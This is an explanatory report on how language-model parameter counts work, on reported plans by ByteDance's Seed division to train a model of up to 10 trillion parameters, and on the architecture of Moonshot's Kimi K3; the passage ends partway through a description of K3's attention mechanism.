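# ByteDance's reported 10-trillion-parameter model and the 2026 race among Chinese labs for very large models

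## What a model's parameter count measures

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually state a model's size as its number of parameters, which are the numbers stored in the model. In 2026 several Chinese companies were competing to build very large models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. On 7 August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was training a model with up to 10 trillion, and Alibaba has said it aims for the same size. A model's cost and ability also depend on how it uses its parameters and on how much text the developer trains it on.

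### Parameters and training

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. It takes in text as numbers and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes, each roughly a short word or part of one. The model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that together determine its output. Most of them are the strengths of connections between the network's artificial neurons.

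A layer that connects N neurons to M others has about N × M parameters, and a model's parameter count is the sum over its layers. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, works through an example on its methods page, *Estimation*. The example is the translation model in "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Epoch AI calculates about 210 million parameters, and the paper reports 213 million.

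A model's parameters get their values from training, not from an engineer. Developers start with random values and have the model predict the next word in a snippet of text, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains. A separate algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. The model repeats this exercise trillions of times. This is pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

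Pre-training produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. Post-training turns it into a usable product. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs (a correct proof, a program that runs) and penalises bad ones. Some also use distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. These methods change the parameters' values but ordinarily not their number, so a company that is still pre-training a model knows its size but not how good the product will be. Size and quality can diverge considerably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, rather than to size alone.

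### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Most of the largest recent models are instead mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so one number is not enough to describe their size.

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, the experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describe the same routine for choosing among them. The token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, h. A router, itself a small learned layer, multiplies that list by a table of weights and so produces one score per expert. The k experts with the highest scores run, and the others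 do nothing. The layer then adds up the outputs, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i(h)\, E_i(h)$$

Here E<sub>i</sub>(h) is the output of expert i and g<sub>i</sub>(h) is its weight in the sum. The next layer's router then selects again from that layer's own experts. An expert is therefore part of one layer rather than a small self-contained model. Many designs add a shared expert that runs for every token regardless of the router's scores.

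Suppose a model has 50 layers, each with 100 experts of 20 million parameters, and the router in each layer picks 4 of them for each token. The rest of the model (attention, the routers, and the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back) has 6 billion parameters, and every token uses all of them.

- The experts hold 50 × 100 × 20 million = 100 billion parameters, so the model stores 106 billion. These are its total parameters, the figure companies usually quote.
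- One token passes through 50 × 4 × 20 million = 4 billion parameters' worth of experts, plus the common 6 billion. The model has 10 billion active parameters.

If each layer has 200 experts and still runs 4, the total rises to 206 billion parameters, and the active count stays at 10 billion, apart from a slightly larger router.

Real models obey the same bookkeeping. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open model, has eight experts per layer and runs two, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters. Those two figures are enough to recover the split. Six idle experts account for the difference of 34 billion, which makes each about 5.7 billion and leaves a little under 2 billion for everything else. (The guide's own breakdown assigns 5 billion to attention, which would make the active count 15.5 billion.)

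The gap between total and active parameters has since widened. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on a predecessor of K3, describes a model with 384 experts per mixture-of-experts layer, 8 of which run on each token along with one shared expert. The model has 1.04 trillion total parameters and 32.6 billion active ones. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model whose design K2 largely follows, has 671 billion total and 37 billion active. K2 is therefore about 55% larger by total parameters, the usual measure of size, but uses fewer parameters on each token.

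Moonshot chose this design because its small-scale experiments showed that adding experts while holding the number of active parameters fixed reduced the model's prediction error. With 48 total experts for every active one, the model reached a given error with 1.69 times less training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) than with 8 for every active one. The extra experts also made the infrastructure more complicated. If the result holds at larger scale, a lab short of chips has good reason to increase its total parameters much faster than its active ones.

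Active counts are also less exact than total counts, because engineers disagree about what to include. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) breaks down a model's 31,749,975,232 parameters by component. Experts hold 94 per cent of them. The active count is 3.31 billion under Nvidia's convention, which excludes the table that turns incoming tokens into numbers, and 3.75 billion with the table included. This 13 per cent difference is small compared with the tenfold gap between total and active counts, but it means that a small difference between two companies' active counts may only reflect different counting methods.

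### Memory, quantization and stored knowledge

A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs. The next token may go to any expert, so all the experts have to stay in memory even though each token uses only a small fraction of them, as *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out.

The memory needed to store a model's parameters depends on the number format. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a trillion parameters fill two terabytes. Quantization means storing parameters with fewer bits each, which saves memory and speeds up use but rounds every value. Eight bits halve the memory needed, and four bits roughly halve it again. In *HyPAIC*, a hardware study from the memory maker SK hynix, Ha, Rhee and colleagues (2026) calculate that in Nvidia's 4-bit format a 1-trillion-parameter model needs 562.5 gigabytes for its weights alone and a 1.6-trillion model needs 900. That is 4.5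 bits per parameter, because the format also stores scaling factors that groups of parameters share. A desktop AI computer with 128 gigabytes could hold at most 227 billion parameters in this format, with no room left for the text being processed. In Ha and colleagues' simulations, running a 1-trillion model at an acceptable speed took eight such machines.

The total parameter count also affects how much a model can know. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on invented biographies, with random birth dates, universities and employers, so that they could calculate exactly how much information the text contained. After enough training, the models retained about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter across a range of sizes and shapes. (These are bits of information learned, not the 16 or 4 bits used to store each parameter.) At that rate, a model of 7 billion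 parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used a different method on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Idle experts count towards this capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a mixture of 32 experts that ran only 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time, and a dense model of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much. Tests of real models also support this. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) put obscure factual questions to open models of known size. Among mixtures of experts, total parameters accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41 per cent.

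A model may, however, store less than its capacity. Reaching the 2-bit figure required about a thousand exposures to each fact during training; with a hundred, the figure dropped to 1 bit. When useful text made up one part in eight of the training data and the rest was junk, models trained on a hundred exposures stored 20 times less of the useful part. Rounding a model's weights can also reduce capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss when they quantized finished models to 8 bits, but at 4 bits capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. That loss may not apply to K3, because its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 4-bit weights with quantization-aware training, which exposes the model to the rounding during training.

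### Arithmetic and training compute

Active parameters determine, to a good approximation, how much arithmetic each token costs. Every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model performs about two operations per active parameter to process a token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to nudge each parameter, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one. Two plus four makes six:

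**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The European Commission (2025) includes the rule for dense models, whose active and total parameter counts are the same, in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. In one of its examples, training a model of 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²², operations. For a mixture of experts, Epoch AI advises counting only the experts that run. Kimi K2 has 32.6 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using K2's total parameters instead would give an answer 32 times too high.

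The computation needed to train a model depends as much on the token count as on the parameter count, though the token count seldom appears in headlines. Another model on the European Commission's list has only 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as the first, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Training it took 1.3 × 10²³ operations, well over 1.5 times as many as the larger model required.

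The rule is approximate. The derivation in JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a tutorial for users of that programming library, leaves out the arithmetic of comparing tokens with one another in attention, which is small for short texts but large for long ones. Moonshot's engineers calculated that doubling the number of attention heads, the units that make those comparisons, would raise the arithmetic of running K2 on a text of 128,000 tokens by 83 per cent. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) cautions that equal active parameter counts do not mean equal arithmetic when one model is dense and the other a mixture of experts. Post-training adds further arithmetic. The rule is still accurate enough to distinguish a run of 10²⁴ operations from one of 10²⁵, which is sufficient for most comparisons between labs.

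Running a trained model requires both memory and arithmetic, so neither its total nor its active parameter count is enough to determine the cost of serving users. Epoch AI finds that a mixture of experts is more efficient to run than a dense model with the same total parameters, but less efficient than a dense model with the same active parameters.

### What "10 trillion parameters" leaves open

A total of 10 trillion parameters, together with the number format, determines how much memory the weights occupy. It also puts a loose upper limit on how many facts the model could hold. The computation needed for training depends on how many parameters the model uses on each token and how many tokens it is trained on. A model with K2's proportions would use about 310 billion of its 10 trillion parameters on each token, while a dense one would use them all and need about 32 times as many operations.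 Training on twice as many tokens would double the compute in either case. The total alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the model took more computation to train than a rival a tenth of its size.

Outsiders can work out a model's total and active parameter counts if the developer publishes the model. Open weights are parameters that anyone may download under the developer's licence. Many labs post them on the website Hugging Face in the Safetensors format, which lists every block of numbers in the model with its dimensions. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains that a short request retrieves this list without the weights, and that adding up the sizes of the blocks gives the total. The settings needed to run the model include the number of experts used per token, which allows the active count to be calculated. A company that releases a complete set of weights therefore cannot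 hide or inflate the parameter count, though it can still withhold the number of training tokens and the amount of compute, which the weights don't record.

Users of a closed model send text to the company's servers and receive text back, but they have no access to the parameters, and many companies disclose nothing about the model's size. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which grades AI developers on what they make public, gave Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI no points in 2025 for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies were especially opaque about training data and training compute. Outsiders can try to infer a closed model's size from its price and speed, but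 Li estimates that the result is uncertain by a factor of two or more. Li proposes estimating size from how many questions about obscure facts a model answers correctly. That method is uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction, so a model it sized at 3 trillion parameters might have 1 trillion or 9 trillion.

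## ByteDance's reported model of up to 10 trillion parameters

ByteDance has not announced a 10-trillion-parameter model. Public information about it comes from two press reports, published a day apart in August 2026 and based on unnamed sources, and from later remarks by the company's founder and one of its managers. The work is being done by Seed, the division ByteDance created in 2023 to develop large AI models. Seed makes the language models behind Doubao, a chatbot with more than 200 million daily users, and the Seedance series of video-generation models.

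### Two reports a day apart

LatePost, a Chinese business publication, broke the story on the evening of 6 August. Chen and Gao (2026) reported in *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响* that ByteDance was discussing training a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, which would be larger than any Chinese model then known. Xiang Liang, head of Seed's Foundation team, would lead the project and work with Shen Ke, who is responsible for the language models' pre-training data. Both came from ByteDance's search, advertising and recommendation teams. Seed was already reassigning responsibilities and resources for the project, but the plan was at an early stage and ByteDance might never release the model.

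The Financial Times followed on 7 August with a report of a larger model at a later stage of development. Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that ByteDance was training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, according to iFeng Tech's summary, *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026). The model was in early pre-training, which usually lasts three to six months. If all went well, ByteDance would then fine-tune and release it. The model's exact size would not be certain until later.

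The same day, Palyekar reported for Reuters that the agency could not immediately verify the story and that ByteDance had not immediately responded to a request for comment. The company had still not responded late that evening, according to Zhidongxi's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026), whose headline misprints 10 trillion as 1 billion.

| | LatePost, 6 August | Financial Times, 7 August |
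|---|---|---|
| Size | more than 5 trillion parameters | up to 10 trillion parameters |
| Stage | under discussion | early pre-training |
| Sources | unnamed people, some of them at ByteDance | three unnamed people |
| Outlook | release uncertain | fine-tuning and release if all goes well; exact size still open |

The two sizes are compatible, since any figure between 5 and 10 trillion satisfies both reports. For the earlier article, ByteDance employees told Chen and Gao that the aim was to reach several times the size of rivals' models in one step. That fits the higher figure better, because a model of 10 trillion parameters would be 3.6 times as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3, compared with only 1.8 times for a model of 5 trillion.

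The two accounts of how far the work had got are harder to reconcile, because a company doesn't normally pre-train a model while still discussing whether to train it. The Financial Times's sources may have had newer information. The model's exact size was also reportedly still open, but developers normally know the size while they are pre-training, although they can enlarge a partly trained model, for example by copying some of its experts. If ByteDance had really not settled the size, the "pre-training" of early August may have consisted of trial runs on smaller versions, which labs use to choose a design. Engineers could have been doing these runs while managers were still discussing the full model. Alternatively, the three people may not have known the size and may have given the largest number they had heard.

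Together, the reports are reasonable evidence that Seed was working towards a language model much larger than K3. The evidence for 10 trillion parameters is weaker, because that figure is an upper limit from three unnamed people. Neither report gives an active parameter count or the number of training tokens.

### Repetitions of the figure

Later articles repeated the 10-trillion figure without adding a new source. TNW's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier* changed "up to" 10 trillion to "around" 10 trillion. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *From TikTok to Frontier AI* repeated the Financial Times story and included Reuters' caveat that Reuters could not verify the report.

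In November the 10-trillion-parameter figure reappeared alongside real news about ByteDance, which made it look better confirmed than it was. The Paper, a state-backed Chinese outlet, had its own sources for remarks by ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, but attributed the figure to foreign media, according to the reprint in Yicai's *张一鸣再发声谈字节AI* (2026). A week later, TMTPost's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图* placed the foreign reports "at the same time" as those remarks, although the Financial Times story was by then three months old. Bloomberg also had sources who described an internal meeting of ByteDance's AI staff, but it cited the Financial Times for the model's size, according to IT Home's *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似Meta Muse的AI助手* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg article.

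TMTPost also repeated a claim, attributed only to an unspecified leak on the foreign internet, that Zhang is personally leading the 10-trillion-parameter project. No first-hand report has surfaced to support it, and Chen and Gao, who had sources close to Seed, named Xiang as the leader. Zhang does take part in ByteDance's AI strategy. According to TNW's *ByteDance is preparing a real-time spatial video model under Zhang Yiming*, Bloomberg has reported that he is personally overseeing a different project, a model that generates interactive 3D scenes for headsets. Someone may have confused the two projects, but that is a guess.

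### The bet on size

Seed's language models had a disappointing first half of 2026. Chen and Gao report that Seed 2.0, released in mid-February, won praise inside ByteDance for coping with a rush of Doubao users over the Chinese New Year but made little impression on the market. At almost the same time Zhipu, a Beijing developer, released GLM-5, which many in the industry considered the first Chinese model to match Anthropic's Opus series. Moonshot's K3 followed in July. Both companies' models were strong at programming. Zhipu's annual recurring revenue passed 1 billion dollars, and Moonshot's passed 300 million.

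The difference affected ByteDance's sales. Its cloud business, Volcano Engine, sells access to Seed's models and aimed to raise revenue from about 15 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 40 billion in 2026. In June, however, customers used 28 to 40 per cent fewer tokens than planned. More than half of the tokens they did use were for video and image models rather than language models. According to a report in the Chinese magazine Caixin, relayed by Zhidongxi, chief executive Liang Rubo conceded at a company meeting on 6 August that Doubao's models did not stand out at programming.

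Several ByteDance employees told Chen and Gao that these setbacks were one reason for considering the larger model. Seed would try to take the lead by building a model far bigger than its rivals', instead of trying to catch up with models of the usual size. A person close to Seed described the plan as "like a gamble". Other labs were also moving to larger models. Elon Musk's xAI had enlarged the model underlying its Grok chatbot from 500 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters and was talking of 6 trillion for the next one.

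ByteDance had recently succeeded with a smaller bet on model size. In 2025 most developers of video models believed that more pre-training would bring little improvement, and they were shifting to post-training. Late that year Zeng Yan, a researcher on Seedance, argued at a team dinner for a model of at least 200 billion parameters. Some colleagues thought 100 billion safer, but Seed's leaders approved the larger model, according to Leiphone's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, which cites the business outlet 36Kr. Seedance 2.0 came out in February 2026 with 200 billion parameters and quickly gained a reputation as the best video model in the world.

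A language model of 10 trillion parameters would be fifty times as large as Seedance 2.0, and success with Seedance is little evidence that the larger model will succeed. Seedance's core algorithm team had just over ten people, whereas a very large language model requires far more data, systems engineering on a different scale, and close cooperation among many departments. Seed had already run into trouble with a smaller model. In the second half of 2025, training of its next Doubao model became unstable as the model grew, and at one point could hardly continue. According to Leiphone, which cites LatePost, several teams spent about three months changing the architecture and the data before the model was ready.

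### The refusal to distil rivals' models

Zhang has ruled out distillation, the quickest way for Seed to catch up. In late July, he and Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, held a meeting for the whole division. Zhang said that distillation improves a model in the short run but only copies what Anthropic's Claude can already do, Chen and Gao report. A lab that relies on it can keep getting closer to its rival but will find it very hard to overtake it. He was willing to let Seed's models lag for a while and wanted the team to aim for the highest intelligence it could reach. He told staff that developing AI takes "long-termism and delayed gratification", a remark reported by The Paper and repeated in The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports*.

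The scope of the rule is uncertain. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) notes that Zhang was speaking at an internal Seed meeting and that the original report did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation. Zhang objected to copying other companies' models, so Seed might still be able to train smaller products on the outputs of its own largest model. That would make a very large model useful even if ByteDance never released it.

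Zhu Wenjia, who led Seed when it was founded and now works on post-training, gave a more technical explanation on 3 December, speaking publicly at a ceremony for ByteDance's scholarship winners. Seed later published the speech, and Wang (2026) reproduced it in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*. Zhu first argued that distillation will become less useful. Much of its value comes from the reasoning a strong model writes out before it answers. Zhu expects future models to do more of this reasoning in internal numbers that people cannot read, and the remaining text to become stranger.

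His second argument, which he considered more important, was that distillation makes it harder for a lab to learn from its own work. If a team adds a few trillion tokens of good distilled data in post-training, the model improves quickly, but the team can no longer tell how much of the result came from pre-training, or whether that pre-training was any good. After several rounds, the team may have a strong product without having learned how to build the next one.

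This concern is reasonable, but a team that uses distillation can still judge its pre-training by the model's error in predicting text, which engineers can measure before any distilled data enters. Zhu said that this error had fallen quite fast in Seed's internal models during the year. A lab could also post-train two copies of the same base model, one with distilled data for customers and one without it for research. Zhu's argument still partly holds, because training two copies would take more computing power and prediction error is an incomplete guide to how useful the finished model will be. Zhang's point about copying applies most clearly to a lab that only imitates. A lab can also start from a distilled model and improve it with reinforcement learning, which can reward answers that the teacher model would not have found.

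Employees have also suggested a political motive. Two people who attended the July meeting told the news site The Information that the decision had to do with TikTok, according to Shopifreaks' *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming rules out distillation on its AI models* (2026). ByteDance still runs TikTok's commercial business worldwide, and training on the outputs of American models would invite new scrutiny from Washington. But Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026), citing the newsletter Pekingnology, dates the policy to 2023, before American retaliation over distillation was a commercial concern. The earlier date makes politics less likely to be the full explanation but doesn't rule it out, because TikTok was in trouble in Washington well before 2023. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of distilling its models, but ByteDance is not among them.

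The main argument against refusing to distill is that it could put ByteDance at a disadvantage. Zhu acknowledged that distillation is the easiest option for a company that wants a strong model within a few months. He also said that ByteDance could end up in a very weak position or suffer serious consequences if it falls behind or fails to reach the front on its own, according to Deng Yongyi and Zhang Yuxin (2026), in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*. Some of the harm is immediate, because customers who need a good programming model now will buy one from another company, and ByteDance loses both their money and the feedback from their work. Seed debated the question fiercely before the leadership decided.

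The refusal also makes the size of the next model matter more, because without its rivals' outputs Seed has to improve through its own data, methods and scale. Zhu said that small models can do well on everyday tasks but reach their limit early on rare and difficult ones, and that ByteDance therefore could not avoid scaling up, even if it took longer and cost more.

### Seed's reorganisation

Wu Yonghui joined Seed in early 2025 after nearly 17 years at Google, most recently as a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind. Leiphone reports that soon after arriving he spoke with more than 100 of Seed's core researchers and concluded that its groups worked together poorly. Zhu at first shared the leadership with him, then began reporting to him in October 2025. Seed now has about 1,000 researchers and engineers.

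In August 2026 Seed reorganised the team that develops its foundation models, the general-purpose models on which ByteDance builds its products. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) lists four new departments:

- Pretrain Data prepares the material for pre-training.
- Horizon RL works on reinforcement learning.
- Product Posttrain-Work adapts models for business use and for agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Qin Yujia, who previously worked on software agents, leads it.
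- Product Posttrain-Chat adapts models for consumer conversations. Zhu Wenjia leads it.

Previously, separate groups for text, code, vision and speech each prepared their own training data, and many also did their own post-training. The internal announcement mentioned merging similar work and reducing overlap, according to TMTPost, and the heads of all four departments report directly to Wu. ByteDance has traditionally let several teams compete on the same problem and then backed the winner. Even with its large stock of chips, it could no longer do this for many models at once.

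A single very large model gives ByteDance another reason to merge its four data groups. Seed wants its next-generation model to handle language, code, images and speech in one network. Someone has to decide how much of each kind of data to train it on and when, because more of one kind can weaken the model's performance on another. Separate groups, each responsible for one field, are poorly suited to making that decision.

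The reorganisation gives some support to LatePost's account. Chen and Gao had reported on 6 August that Seed was reorganising for the larger model, and by 20 August the new departments were in place. But Seed had good reasons to merge overlapping teams even without a model of 5 or 10 trillion parameters, so the new structure is not evidence for either number. In October Seed added a safety and alignment department with about ten core researchers. According to IT Home, Seed was the first large Chinese AI lab to set up an independent department for this work.

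### Statements in November and December

Zhang spoke to ByteDance's AI staff again in the autumn, according to both Bloomberg and The Paper. He said ByteDance could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not catch up with them until 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Each outlet cited its own sources, so this remark is better supported than the model's size. He also said the limited amount of pre-training data was the problem that most needed attention.

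If the Financial Times was right about the schedule, ByteDance could finish pre-training a model of up to 10 trillion parameters about two or three years before the date Zhang gave. He evidently does not expect one very large model to close the gap. His estimate may also allow for further progress by American labs in the meantime.

Zhu's talk on 3 December was the first time a Seed manager had publicly described the division's technical approach. He said that ByteDance was still well behind the leading labs and had decided not to invest in any other company that develops general-purpose models, so that it could concentrate its resources on a larger base model for Seed's next generation. He believed more parameters would help the model learn from valuable patterns that appear only rarely in the data.

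Zhu confirmed that ByteDance wants its next model to be larger but gave no parameter count. Deng Yongyi and Zhang Yuxin, who reported the talk on the day, wrote that the model would be markedly larger, but in the published text that Wang reproduced, Zhu says only that Seed wants to make it "larger". He also said that Seed had spent the year exploring how to train bigger models and improving low-precision training, which does the arithmetic with fewer bits per number to save time and memory. Both would help ByteDance prepare for the model that LatePost and the Financial Times described, but they would be just as useful for a model of 3 trillion parameters.

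### When pre-training could end

If pre-training began in early August 2026 and takes three to six months, it would end between early November 2026 and early February 2027. As of 5 December, it could have finished already or have up to about two months left. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and testing come afterwards, and neither report estimated how long they would take.

Several things could push these dates back. A three-month interruption like the one in 2025 would extend the slower schedule to early May 2027. If LatePost was right that ByteDance was still discussing the project on 6 August, the main run may have started weeks or months later, or not at all. The usual three to six months may also be too short for a model this large. Outsiders cannot calculate the training time because ByteDance has not disclosed the number of active parameters, training tokens or chips.

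By early December, no release had confirmed or refuted the report. According to IT Home's summary of Bloomberg, Seed's last major language model was Seed 2.1, released in June, and the team acknowledged then that it could still improve on the hardest open-ended tasks and on frontier research problems. Leiphone's 1 December survey of Seed's work mentions no later model, and on 3 December Zhu was still describing the next generation as yet to come.

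Even a release might not reveal the parameter count. ByteDance published the weights of a series called Seed-OSS in 2025, but it offers its main language models through its own apps and Volcano Engine. If it does the same with the next model, outsiders will have to rely on any figure the company gives.

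## Moonshot's Kimi K3, the largest model whose size can be checked

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, three weeks before the reports about ByteDance, and published the weights on 27 July, so anyone can check its size. Nobody outside ByteDance can do that for the reported 10-trillion-parameter model. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, which Moonshot rounds to 2.8 trillion, and 104 billion of them are active. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) called it the world's largest open-source model by parameter count. K3 accepts text, images and video, and it can work with about a million tokens at once.

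### Counting the parameters

The model card on Hugging Face lists enough dimensions to work out K3's total number of parameters by hand. K3 has 93 layers. The first has an ordinary feed-forward network, and each of the other 92 has 896 experts. Each expert consists of three tables of weights. Two each convert a list of 3,584 numbers into a list of 3,072, and the third converts their combined result back into a list of 3,584.

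- One expert has 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 = 33 million parameters.
- The 896 experts of one layer have 29.6 billion.
- The experts of all 92 layers have 2.72 trillion, or 98 per cent of the model.

The router picks 16 experts per layer for each token, so 16 × 33 million × 92 = 48.6 billion expert parameters are active. Every token also passes through the 55 billion parameters outside the routed experts, which brings the total to 104 billion active parameters.

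The settings on SemiAnalysis's page about K3 allow a rough breakdown of those 55 billion. Attention accounts for about 36 billion, and the two shared experts in each layer account for about 12 billion. About 5 billion more are in tables that narrow each token's list of numbers before it reaches the experts and widen it afterwards. The routers, the first layer's feed-forward network and the vocabulary make up most of the rest.

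More than half of K3's active parameters are therefore outside the experts that the router chooses. Before Moonshot released the weights, the education company DeepLearning.AI estimated in *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026) that K3 had only 50 billion active parameters. Multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896 gives exactly 50 billion, so DeepLearning.AI probably assumed that K3 uses the same fraction of all its parameters as of its experts.

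Tim Rots, a programmer who rebuilt the architecture from the technical report, wrote a script that counts the parameters in every component. The total is 2.778 trillion parameters, of which 104.108 billion are active, compared with 2.78 trillion and 104.2 billion in the report.

The size of the download provides another check. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the weights take up 1.56 terabytes. K3 stores its experts' weights in a 4-bit format with an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which averages 4.25 bits per parameter. At that rate, 2.72 trillion parameters take up 1.45 terabytes. The other 55 billion, at 16 bits each, add 0.11 terabytes, for a total of 1.56. Both checks confirm only K3's size, because a model padded with useless experts would also pass them.

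### How K3 differs from K2

| | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Experts per layer | 384 | 896 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 16 |
| Shared experts | 1 | 2 |
| Width of the experts' input | 7,168 | 3,584 |
| Longest text | 128,000 tokens | about 1 million tokens |

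Moonshot describes K3 as sparser than K2, and it does use a smaller share of its experts (one in 56, compared with one in 48). But it uses a slightly larger share of its parameters, 3.7 per cent compared with 3.1, because it has 2.7 times as many total parameters as K2 and 3.2 times as many active ones. Most of this increase comes from the attention layers and shared experts, which run for every token.

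K3's training compute is unknown because it depends on the number of training tokens, which the model card, the launch post and the technical report's abstract do not give. Detailed summaries of the report by the newsletter ArXivIQ and in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* also omit it. If Moonshot trained K3 on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did K2, pre-training took about 10²⁵ operations, compared with 3 × 10²⁴ for K2. Twice as many tokens would have required about 2 × 10²⁵.

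### Training a model with 896 experts per layer

Adding experts creates three problems. The experts may not fit on the available chips or exchange data quickly enough, the router may leave some of them unused, and the numbers passing through them may grow out of control. Moonshot changed the expert layers to deal with each one.

**Latent experts.** K3 represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers. A table of weights compresses the list to 3,584 numbers before the chosen experts process it, and another table expands the sum of their outputs back to full width. The shared experts work at full width. Halving the input halves each chosen expert's size, so the same number of full-width experts would have held about 5.4 trillion parameters. It also halves the data that chips exchange, because the experts are spread over many chips and each token has to be sent to whichever chips hold its 16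 experts.

**Quantile Balancing.** Without correction, a router tends to overuse some experts. An expert that receives more tokens learns more, so it gets higher scores and receives still more tokens, while others get none and stop learning. DeepSeek's earlier method added a correction, called a bias, to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underloaded ones by the same fixed amount. With almost a thousand experts, that amount is hard to choose. If it is too large, the loads swing back and forth, and if it is too small, they take too long to even out, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a close reading of the technical report.

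Quantile Balancing instead calculates the bias directly. Each token goes to 16 of 896 experts, so in a batch of 5,600 tokens, every expert should receive 100. For each token, the method finds the score an expert must beat to be in the top 16, then measures how far each expert's score is above or below it. If an expert fell short by 0.3 on its 100th-best token and by 0.4 on its 101st-best, adding 0.4 to all its scores puts exactly 100 tokens above the threshold. The router uses the new biases on the next step. The result is approximate because all the experts' biases change at once and the next batch contains different text.

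A real batch has millions of tokens spread over many chips, and collecting all the scores in one place would be slow. So each chip sorts its results into bins, and the chips add up only the bin counts. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that the amount of data exchanged this way does not depend on the number of tokens. The bias affects which experts run but not how much weight their outputs receive.

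According to the same paper, one bias per expert can correct a lasting imbalance but can't adapt to each small group of tokens. Moonshot handles the remaining unevenness with separate software, MoonEP, which temporarily copies overloaded experts onto chips with spare capacity. Every chip then processes the same number of tokens at each step, so none has to wait for another.

**A bounded activation function.** Inside each expert, two of the weight tables produce pairs of numbers that the expert multiplies together. If both numbers are large, their product is very large, and a chain of such products can make training fail. K3 puts a soft limit on each factor by replacing its value x with β × tanh(x/β), which leaves small values almost unchanged and makes large ones level off at β. The limit is 4 for one factor and 25 for the other, so no product can exceed 100. K3 also rescales the combined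 output of the experts before expanding it to full width. Keeping values in a narrow range also helps because low-precision arithmetic cannot represent extreme numbers accurately.

### Long texts and many layers

Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, the two features Moonshot mentions first in its announcement, make it more efficient to process long texts and easier to train a model with many layers. They have little to do with the number of experts.

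Standard attention keeps a record of every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them, so memory and computation grow with the length of the text. Kimi Delta Attention replaces this record with a fixed-size table of 128 × 128 numbers for each of a layer's 96 attention heads. For every new token, the head scales down the table's old contents, using a separate rate for each row. It then erases what the table returns for the new token's key, a list of numbers that works like an address, and writes the new information under that key.

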